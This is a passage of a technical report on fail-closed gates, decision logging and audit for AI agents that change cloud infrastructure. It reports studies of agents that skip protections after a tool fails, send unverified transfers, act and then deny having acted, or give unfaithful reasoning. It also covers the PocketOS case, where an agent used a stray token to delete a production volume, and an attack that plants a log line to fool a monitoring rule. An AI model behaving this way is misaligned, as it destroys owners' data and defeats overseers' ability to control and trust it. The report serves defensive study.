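### Old evidence, second sources and overrides

An operator can also prepare for missing evidence in other ways. One is to let the gate use a recent reading for a limited time. The age limit follows from the risk that the operator will accept. If a record changes at random $\lambda$ times an hour and every change would make the deletion harmful, the reading can be at most

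$$w = \frac{-\ln(1-p^*)}{\lambda}$$

hours old, where $p^*$ is the threshold. At 0.4%, a record that changes once an hour on average allows a reading about 14 seconds old. A record that changes once a month allows nearly three hours. Legal holds might suit a cache, then, while attachments on a busy system would not.

Cached evidence omits recent changes, including some made to stop the action. Zheng and colleagues' gate, for example, missed revocations because it read an outdated cache. An outage also makes the estimate of $\lambda$ less reliable, because engineers and automatic repairs change records faster than usual.

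The gate can also use a second source for the same fact. If the inventory database is down, the gate could query the storage hosts to check whether any machine has the volume attached. If each source is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time. But two sources that use the same network, login service or database will often fail together. A second source also costs money to maintain, and its answer may conflict with the first. Treating a conflict as unknown is safer than accepting whichever answer permits the action, though it produces more refusals.

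The last resort is an emergency override, such as the matching condition called `breakglass` in a Kubernetes example. Before calling the webhook, the server checks whether the user has a special permission, and if so it skips the webhook. This lets an engineer act while the webhook is down, but it also skips every rule in the webhook, including those that could still produce a clear result.

A narrower override would treat unknown results as true but still block actions when a result is false. An engineer could then switch databases without confirmation that the standby was current, but couldn't delete a volume that a check had shown to be attached. This version needs a working gate, so a complete bypass may still be necessary. In either case, the agent shouldn't have the override permission, because it could then bypass the gate built to control it. Overrides should also expire, because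 one left on after an incident keeps the gate off even though nobody decided that it should stay off.

### What counts as verified

All these methods assume that the gate can tell evidence from a claim. A reading isn't independent evidence if the party requesting the action can write it. OKD warns that if an administrator uses a Kubernetes label to select which requests a gate checks, users may be able to skip the gate by setting the label themselves. For the volume, an `owner_approved` tag proves little if the agent can edit tags.

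| Precondition | Weak evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not attached | The agent's summary of an earlier listing | The gate's own query to the storage service |
| Owner approves | A tag that the agent can edit | A record that only the owner's account can write |
| Surviving copy | The agent's message that it made a snapshot | The storage service's record of a completed snapshot |

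Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, build these distinctions into ARGUS, a system that enforces security requirements when an agent changes its plan. ARGUS treats a requirement as met only if the protective tool succeeded or ARGUS observes the required state itself, so a call to the tool isn't enough. If a task requires a backup before a file is changed, ARGUS looks for a separate copy with exactly the original contents, whichever tool made it. A backup made after the change fails this test.

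ARGUS also accepts evidence only for the specific details it covers. A scan for sensitive information, or a permission to upload, applies to one user, one file with particular contents and one destination, so editing the file invalidates the scan. In a payment test, changing a fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the earlier approval, even though the new fee was still within the permitted limit.

### Whether agents stop by themselves

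A gate would need to refuse less often if agents recognised missing evidence and stopped on their own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and acting at random regardless of the details can be expected to score at most 25%.

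The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. Models newer than these are now in use, but this history is a reason to test them rather than assume they stop more reliably.

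How often models stopped depended heavily on the kind of missing evidence. Among task pairs whose normal version the model could complete, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped every time a critical tool failed, but no model stopped more than 52.5% of the time when two sources conflicted. In one of these conflicts, a file was labelled as the 2024 version and the registry listed 2025. A gate can catch such a conflict by comparing the two fields, if someone has written the rule. The agent's own restraint is still useful because a gate can't catch a request that doesn't say which of two volumes the user means.

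In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared during the task, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the relevant information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each sent an unauthorised \$500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. A gate that required a verification record would have blocked both transfers because their verification status was unknown.

Agents' reports that they had not acted were also unreliable. Liu and colleagues classified 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, as ones in which the agent acted and then reported that it hadn't. An operator who relied on the final message would have missed most of these.

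Half of the tasks are requests for information only, so a gate on writes would not affect them. The models were no more cautious on tasks that would change something. Small differences between models mean little because each model attempted each task once, a pipeline of language models generated the tasks, and another model judged the replies. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

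### After a protective tool fails

When a tool fails, an agent usually looks for another way to finish its task, and the alternative may omit a protection that the original method included. If a file scanner is down, for example, the agent may use a different upload tool and send the file unscanned. Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens by making backup, scanning and access-checking tools fail during 12 kinds of task.

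The researchers tested seven models in the first experiment. When the protective tool failed, the agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When the researchers injected faults at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a check of the result alone would have recorded a success. Agents also skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no injected fault.

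A second experiment with four models varied what the broken tool reported. The agents continued unprotected in 43 of 143 runs after "failed", 44 of 143 after "incomplete" and 48 of 142 after "unknown". These similar rates suggest that clearer wording from the tool wouldn't have helped much. In 68 runs, agents continued even after a check of cryptographically signed evidence showed them that the protection was missing.

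ARGUS keeps the requirements outside the agent. A trusted set of rules determines which requirements apply to an action in the current state, and ARGUS lists those that lack valid evidence:

$$U = \{\,o \in O(a,s) : o \text{ has no valid evidence in state } s\,\}.$$

Here $O(a,s)$ is the set of requirements for action $a$ in state $s$, and ARGUS refuses the action unless $U$ is empty. If a scanner fails, the scanning requirement stays in $U$, but the agent keeps any permission it already has. The agent may also submit a new plan. ARGUS tries the plan on copies of the files and records, then checks each step again when the agent carries it out.

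Ma and colleagues compared three arrangements in 864 runs: no gate, a gate that only blocked, and the same gate with guidance on acceptable ways to continue. All 97 losses of protection occurred without a gate. None occurred in the 576 planned runs with a gate, but the researchers acknowledge that a correctly placed gate should produce this result by construction. The amount of work the agents could still finish is more informative.

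When protective tools failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the gate that only blocked actions and 21 of 33 with the gate that also gave guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 without guidance and 35 of 35 with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance, and Qwen Plus gained less from it. Agents had the same tools with both gates, and the gates accepted only 23 submitted plans in total, so most of the benefit probably came from the feedback. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that agents repeat fewer unsafe actions when they are told which failed condition caused a block.

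A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In one database task, an agent without a gate ran its query even though the access check was incomplete. A gate that only blocked actions stopped the query but left the task unfinished. When the agent also received guidance, it used an equivalent check and a restricted view of the data.

ARGUS checks permission again at each step rather than relying on the original permission. In 112 scripted cases where permission had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm, it rejected every final action, while a version that relied on the original permission allowed them all. An outage of the permission service would therefore stop all work that needs permission, including repairs.

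### Asking a person

Instead of refusing, the gate can hold the action and refer the question to a person. That person can resolve an unknown only if they have evidence that the gate lacks. The head of accounting, for example, may know about a quarterly job that nobody registered, but an on-call engineer who sees only the agent's proposal and an "approve" button has less information than the gate. Approval from the volume's owner can satisfy the permission rule, but it isn't evidence that a snapshot exists.

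How much an approval reduces the risk depends on how carefully people read the request. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. Suppose that 1% of unverified deletions would do harm, and that a reviewer with the same record approves every safe one. The share of harmful deletions among those approved is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99} \approx 0.87\%,$$

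which is barely lower and still more than twice the 0.4% threshold. To bring it below the threshold, the reviewer would have to catch about 60% of the harmful ones. An engineer who is responsible for the data may do better than the testers, but an operator can measure this only by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the engineer should refuse.

A request to a reviewer should name the unknown fact and ask for evidence about it. A reviewer can easily say yes to "Approve deletion of vol-A?" without checking anything. If the request is "The snapshot service has not responded. Can you confirm a complete backup made after 1 October?", the reviewer has to look something up, and the gate can store a specific fact with the reviewer's name and an expiry time. Once the answer arrives, the gate has to read the other facts again. If nobody answers in time, the precondition is still unknown,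 and the gate follows its fail-closed or fail-open setting.

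## Recording and explaining decisions

A company may have to justify a deletion months later, when the volume no longer exists and the person who approved it has changed jobs. The main evidence is then the record the gate stored when it made the decision. That record must contain every input to $v = g(a, s, r)$ so that a third party can run the gate again and compare verdicts. It should also contain the approval and the actual effect, because an ALLOW verdict doesn't prove that the deletion happened.

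### The record for volume A

Volume A had no attachment, no references and a good snapshot, so the gate allowed its deletion. With invented names and dates, the record could look like this:

```yaml
decision_id: d-4471
proposal:
  tool: delete_volume
  arguments: {volume: vol-A}
  requested_by: cost-agent
  model: example-model-2026-09
state:
  now: 2026-10-31T14:05:12Z
  volume_version: 17
  account: acct-12
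  task_accounts: [acct-12]
  owner: data-platform
  task_approved_by: [data-platform]
  attached_to: none
  references: []
  last_write: 2026-09-28T02:10:44Z
  snapshot: {id: snap-88, complete: true, survives: true,
             time: 2026-10-01T03:00:00Z}
  legal_hold: false
  retain_until: none
rules:
  version: 4.2
  permits_matched: [delete_volume]
  blocks_matched: []
verdict: ALLOW
approval:
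  approver: m.ortiz, for data-platform
  covers: delete vol-A
  expires: 2026-10-31T18:00:00Z
effect:
  rows_changed: 1
  status_after: deleted
```

The `state` block contains the values as well as the version number because the deletion may remove version 17, and the number is useful only while someone can look that version up. The gate should also read these values in the same transaction as the write, because values from an earlier check could be out of date.

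Recording the model's name lets an operator who discovers a fault in one model find every change that model proposed, although the gate doesn't use the name. The record needs a separate field for the effect because a call can time out after the service has made the change. After a timeout, that field should contain "unknown" until another program queries the service. Blocked proposals need records too, or nobody can estimate how often each rule blocks a harmless change.

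Published examples tend to record less detail. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) gives a sample log entry for an agent that rolls back faulty software releases. The entry includes the model, the policy version, the proposed and final actions, and the verdict, but not the state version, the matching rule, or the effect. A true-or-false field shows whether a person overrode the agent, but not who did. The policy allows a rollback if the agent's confidence is above 0.8. The sample proposal gives 0.91, while the log entry with the same trace identifier gives 0.92. This is probably a mistake in the illustration, but if the threshold were between those numbers, an auditor couldn't reproduce the verdict.

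### What common tools store

The two most common logs for this kind of gate each leave out part of the record. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a log of each query to the engine, but operators have to enable the log. The Kubernetes server writes no audit log until an administrator provides an audit policy, though managed cloud services often include one. That policy sets a level of detail for each type of request. The lowest level that records anything, `Metadata`, omits the contents of requests and responses.

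| Field | Open Policy Agent | Kubernetes, `Metadata` level |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Yes, as the query's input | Caller, action and object, but not the contents |
| State read | Only what the caller put in the input | No |
| Rule version | Revision of the policy bundle | No |
| Rule that matched | Only if its author gave rules an identifier | Usually only in the error message after a rejection |
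| Model version | Only if the caller put it in the input | No |
| Verdict | Yes | Response code |
| Approver | No separate field | No separate field |
| Actual effect | No | Response code, but not the resulting object |

A designer can fill most of the gaps in Open Policy Agent's log by adding more to the input, but the program that carries out the verdict has to record the effect. Kubernetes can store the submitted and resulting objects at its highest level of detail, but this makes the logs much larger and may copy passwords into them. Even then, the Kubernetes log won't include what a separate gate read from the accounting team's database. An operator could put the same decision identifier in the Kubernetes log and the gate's log and join them afterwards.

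Some settings also make a replay impossible. Open Policy Agent can store the answers to web requests that a rule made during evaluation, but it discards them if they make the entry too large to upload. It can also erase sensitive fields. The entry lists which fields were erased, but an auditor can't recompute a rule that used them. If an operator has set a rate limit, it drops entries above that limit. These choices are sensible for debugging, but when the action is a deletion, it would be safer for the gate to refuse it if it can't store a record of the decision.

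### Running the gate and the model again

To replay the gate, an auditor loads version 4.2 of the rules, supplies the stored state with its `now` value, and checks that the verdict is ALLOW. If it isn't, the record, the archived rules or the gate's code has changed. A match confirms that the rules permit this deletion given the recorded facts, but not that those facts were true.

Replaying the model is much less reliable. A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens. It scores every candidate for the next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always chooses the candidate with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs.

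Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its routines may group the additions differently depending on the batch size. Other people's traffic can therefore change a model's scores very slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this may change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text can then differ.

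Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results, and the steps a model uses to generate text don't depend on which processor finishes first. These findings count against the more common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, gave 80 different answers when it was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the model was run with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

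The fix slows generation. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a later implementation cut the overhead from about 62% to 34%. Another system, LLM-42, enforces determinism only for the requests that need it. A company that runs its own model could therefore turn on exact replay for its infrastructure agent alone.

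Reproducing a decision would also require preserving the hardware and software, since a different processor or software version may produce different numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the type and number of processors and the batch size, even though the software always chose the top-scoring token. Customers of a hosted model don't control the hardware, software or batch size, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current models may not accept a temperature setting.

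*Causal Agent Replay* records the model's output and re-runs only the ordinary code around it, then reports how often a fresh call to the model produces the same action. This rate can mislead. Zheng and colleagues ran four small models on the same scenarios with the same random seeds on two sets of hardware, at a temperature of 0.6. The models chose the same action 96% to 100% of the time, but gave the same version number for the record they had read only 57% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Because an auditor can't count on regenerating the proposal or the version, the decision record should store the proposal exactly as the gate received it, along with the version that the software read.

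### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A complete record is still weak evidence if the operator can edit it after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

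where $\|$ means joining two texts. Suppose someone changes `attached_to` in entry 40 of a 100-entry log. Fingerprint 40 no longer matches, and correcting it breaks number 41, and so on up to number 100.

Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all 61 fingerprints. The chain helps only if a person or system outside that control, such as an auditor or another company, already has a copy of a later fingerprint. Entries added since that copy can still be changed without detection, so if the auditor receives a fingerprint once a day, an operator could rewrite or delete up to a day of entries.

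Checking one entry in a hash chain means recomputing the chain from that entry to the fingerprint the auditor holds. A Merkle tree shortens this. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then those results in pairs, until one fingerprint (the root) remains. For four entries, with $x_i = H(e_i)$, the root is

$$H\big(H(x_1 \| x_2)\ \|\ H(x_3 \| x_4)\big).$$

To show that entry 3 belongs to this log, the operator supplies the entry along with $x_4$ and $H(x_1 \| x_2)$, and the auditor recomputes the root. With a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints. The auditor can check the volume's record without seeing any other records.

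Neither structure can reveal that an entry was never written. If the gate crashes after allowing a deletion but before recording it, and the next decision takes the next number, the chain is still consistent. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the gate's records with an independent list, such as the cloud provider's log of deletions. A deletion without a matching ALLOW record either bypassed the gate or was allowed but not recorded.

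If the snapshot service wrongly reports a complete snapshot, the gate stores `complete: true`, and the fingerprint protects that false value from later correction just as it would protect a true one.

### Rules that depend on recorded history

The quality of the history also matters to the gate itself, because some rules refer to earlier events, as in "delete nothing without a prior approval". In October 2026, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well rules of this kind work on the logs that researchers already publish. They fed recorded runs to MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against rules in temporal logic. One rule was

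$$\Box\,\forall a.\ \big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big),$$

which means that, at every point and for every action $a$, a destructive action requires an approval at some earlier time. Four similar rules covered switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing devices or settings.

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
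| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Attack chains in STAC, a second benchmark | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

At that rate of false alarms among harmless runs (95% interval 22% to 38%), Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking. The study replayed old logs, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed, or what an agent would have done after a block.

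Most of the false alarms occur because the logs contain no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent has no later chance to ask for approval, so none of the 6,899 runs includes one. The rule "no deletion without approval" therefore flags every deletion, and a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where moving money is normal work, the rules flagged 79% of harmless runs.

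The money rule raised fewer false alarms when it used more specific history. Allowing transfers to anyone who already appeared in the account's records cut false alarms on banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also cut detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs, but a pooled test on 700 runs from many models also showed a clear reduction.

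Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own improved rule by adding one line to the history. The line was formatted like a bank record and named the attacker as a known payee. With it in place, the rule no longer flagged 94% of the banking runs it had flagged before. In an email test, a similar trick did the same for 99% of the flagged runs. A hash chain would have protected the planted line like any other entry.

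The repaired rule accepts a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. With this rule, the same attack cleared none of the flagged runs, and detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still succeed. The weak and repaired rules gave identical results on logs without an attack, so an operator who tested only on ordinary traffic would see no reason to prefer the repaired one.

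A rule that permits deletion whenever a mention of a snapshot appears in the log would be vulnerable to the same attack. Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent logs record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval identifier, the state before and after, and the source of each value. They also found that logs can contain approvals when the setting allows them. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask before making changes, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained a user's permission before a change.

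### Why the agent proposed it

The record for volume A shows that the gate allowed the deletion because one permit matched and no block did. It doesn't show why the agent chose that volume, or why it chose to delete the data instead of moving it to cheaper storage. Many systems store the agent's stated reason beside the verdict, and a reader can easily treat the two as equally reliable.

Experiments give reason to be cautious about models' written reasoning. For a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in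 39%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and looked for models that systematically gave both questions the same answer and argued for it each time. They classified 13% of GPT-4o mini's pairs as unfaithful, compared with 0.37% of DeepSeek R1's and 0.04% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

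These rates differ so much because the hint test counts only cases where a hidden influence had already changed the answer, while the paired questions catch only one kind of contradiction in ordinary use. An incident investigator's situation is arguably closer to the hint test, because something has gone wrong and the cause may be a misleading document or tool result that the agent never mentions. Both tests used models from early 2025 or before and asked general questions instead of setting infrastructure tasks, so the percentages don't apply directly to agents on live systems.

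In 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, some agents acted and then reported that they had not. Phi-4-mini often misreported the version number it had just read. An agent's stated reason is still worth storing as a lead, because it may mention a document that an investigator can check. The "confession" that the agent wrote after the PocketOS deletion is likewise useful only as a lead.

An investigator can also look for causes by changing one step of the agent's run and seeing whether the outcome changes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how this can go wrong even in an invented chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps have no effect.

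Suppose the investigator changes an irrelevant step before the retrieval, then reruns everything after it with new random draws. The average change in the outcome is the same as when the investigator changes the retrieval itself, because the retrieval gets a new random value in both cases. Reusing the original random draws for the later steps solves this, and the irrelevant steps then show no effect. But in the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the value, the outcome is ½ regardless of what the retrieval returns, so the retrieval shows no effect either.

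Which step counts as the cause depends on the question. In 60 simulated runs, a method that looked for the step that made the outcome inevitable picked the tool call every time, while one that looked for the step whose own choice made the most difference picked the retrieval in 52. For the deleted volume, those steps might be the call that deleted it and the search that listed it as idle. Mahale's methods need the order of the steps, their inputs and the random draws, which a hosted model generally doesn't provide. Mahale planned to test whether ordinary logs identify the real causes on a live system but had no access to one, so that question is still open.

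### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. For critical infrastructure, this category covers AI used as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

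An agent that deletes idle volumes would probably fall outside this category, even at a power company, unless its failure could endanger people or property. A learned cooling controller is harder to classify, because the recital describes safety components as ones that protect a system without being necessary for it to function, and a data centre can't function for long without cooling. Under another recital, software that only follows rules written by people isn't an AI system, so a deterministic gate isn't one by itself, although the learned component behind it may be.

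The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and on the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own plant can be both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI inside products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

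| Duty | Who | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic event logging (Article 12) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent people to oversee it (Article 26) | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
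| Investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | Exempt |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware that they may trust it too readily. They don't have to approve every action.

In an analysis of the Act's logging rules, Mahale notes that Article 73 requires an investigation but does not specify any record to base it on. The start date for that duty is also open to dispute, because the amendment postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to investigate until December 2027.

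The Act's logging duty is broad but vague. According to Mahale, logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use, but the Act sets a minimum content only for remote biometric identification. A provider of another kind of system could comply without recording the rule that matched, the state that the gate read or the model's version. Technical standards might specify what to log, but the Commission only asked the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12 and added no content of its own. The public enquiry on a draft logging standard ended on 20 August 2026, but drafts at that stage aren't public.

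The six-month minimum may also be too short for infrastructure. If an agent deletes a volume on 31 October and the operator keeps logs only for the minimum period, the record of the deletion can disappear at the end of April. A job that needs the data each September would then fail, and the operator would have no record of the cause.

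## Gates that are bypassed, wrong or harmful

A decision record covers only the changes that went through the gate, and its verdicts are only as good as the gate's code. Computer security has had a standard for such components since 1972, when James Anderson described the *reference monitor* in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use data or a device, and it must meet three demands:

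- Every attempt goes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For an agent that manages storage, this means that no deletion can reach the provider without passing through the gate, that the agent can't use its credentials to change the rules or the records they rely on, and that an engineer can test every rule in the gate.

Companies have published reports on several failures of such checks. Only the PocketOS deletion involved an AI agent, but a check can fail in the same way whether a person or a program proposes the change. The reports mostly cover failures that customers noticed, so they can't show how many bad changes the same checks stopped.

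### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the service, when it ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to delete a storage volume. It looked for an API token (a string of text that works as a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had time to interrupt it.

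Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which doesn't name the customer but includes the same command. The two accounts match on the main events but differ on tokens and backups.

| | PocketOS's founder | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the token | An unrelated file; PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains | The user's machine |
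| Scope of the token | Everything; Railway had no narrower tokens | The whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
| Safeguard on deletion | No confirmation | None in the API; the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | In the same volume, so they went with it; the newest usable copy was three months old | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere |
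| Recovery | No answer after 30 hours | All data recovered |

Crane wrote before the recovery, which explains the last difference. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported that Railway had restored the data, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement by then.

Before the incident, Railway let users undo a volume deletion for 48 hours if they made it in the dashboard, but not if a program made it through the API. Railway has since added the same window to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. These changes protect the data whichever token a program uses. Deleting the database would still take PocketOS offline until someone noticed and undid the deletion.

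The idle-volume rules would probably have blocked this deletion, because a production database's volume is normally attached to a machine. But a gate that PocketOS ran between its agent and Railway would not have received the request, because the agent sent it directly to Railway with a valid token.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a confession. A model generated that reply after the event, so it doesn't establish the cause. An investigator could use logs to check parts of it, such as the statement that nobody had asked for a deletion, but not the claim that the agent had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging.

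The reply also quotes a safety rule from the agent's instructions. As quoted, the rule prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change a code repository, unless the user requests them. A gate that enforced those exact words would have allowed the deletion. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. The request and Railway's response support this conclusion even without the confession.

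### Checks with bugs in them

According to Facebook (2021), its outage of 4 October 2021 began when someone doing routine maintenance ran a command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

Communications of the ACM notes that the command, the tool and the bug remain unspecified, and that Facebook declined to add anything. The rule may have been wrong, or the tool may have failed to carry out a correct refusal.

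The failure also kept engineers from reaching the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency one, and it disabled many of their internal tools. They had to travel to the data centres, where Facebook had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify. Facebook considers the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security.

CrowdStrike, a security company, has published enough detail to show how its check went wrong. Its Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel and looks for signs of an attack, using detection rules that the company sends out in small files. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checks each file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives this sequence:

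1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. The file defining this type listed 21 inputs, but the Falcon code supplied only 20.
2. In tests and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st input had a wildcard, which matches anything. Falcon therefore never tried to read it.
3. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike wrote a rule that required a specific value in the 21st input.
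4. The validator checked the rule against the definition, expected 21 inputs and passed it.
5. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The validator compared the file with an incorrect description of Falcon, so it would presumably have passed the file however many times the check was repeated.

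A gate for cloud actions can have the same problem. Suppose the volume gate reads the field `volume` in each request, but the provider's interface also accepts a list called `volumes`. An agent could send a delete request with volume A in the first field and volume B in the second. The gate would correctly approve A, and the provider would delete both. To prevent this, the gate could reject any request with a field it doesn't recognise, or build a new request from only the fields it has checked.

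The outage also shows the limits of certifying a gate once. Each Windows version of Falcon goes through Microsoft's certification programme, but the tests use the rule files that exist at the time, so they can't cover a file that CrowdStrike writes five months later.

### A file without a check, and a checker that crashed

Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 involved a file that the company had generated itself and sent to its whole network without first checking it against a 200-feature limit. The limit was in the software that read the file, which used it to reserve memory in advance.

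Only the newer version of that software crashed. Cloudflare explains that traffic continued on the older version, but the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots blocked many real people. Those rules may have worked as intended, but the score they relied on was wrong.

A simple check before release could have refused any file with more than 200 features or with duplicate rows, and kept the last good one in use. Engineers ended the outage in much the same way, by stopping new files and restoring an earlier one. An old file makes the detector slower to recognise new bots, but this does far less harm than losing core traffic for three hours.

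Google's outage of June 2025 started in Service Control, which checks every request to Google's cloud interfaces for authorization and sufficient quota. In that sense it met Anderson's requirement that every attempt go through the monitor. When a policy with blank fields made it crash in every region, requests that needed its approval failed. Anderson's requirements are about security, so they don't cover what happens to a service when its monitor stops.

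Google's report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes an off switch for the faulty code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the switch everywhere within 40. In some large regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read policies from. Recovery in one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The company hadn't built in the usual remedy, randomized backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Google's public status page was also down, so the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

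Google now plans to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, but its report doesn't distinguish between quota checks and authorization checks. Failing open is sensible for a quota check, because a few minutes of excess use do little harm. If the authorization check also failed open, a crash would let in callers who have no permission.

Even a gate that never makes a wrong decision reduces availability. If it is down 0.1% of the time and fails closed, it blocks all gated changes for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

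### Permitted steps that do harm together

A gate can be in the right place and free of bugs and still allow a series of actions that together destroy something. The rules allow the agent to delete volume A because a snapshot survives. Suppose the company also allows an agent to delete any snapshot that no machine or template uses. The agent is still trying to cut costs, so it proposes deleting both the volume and the snapshot.

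| Order | First proposal | Second proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
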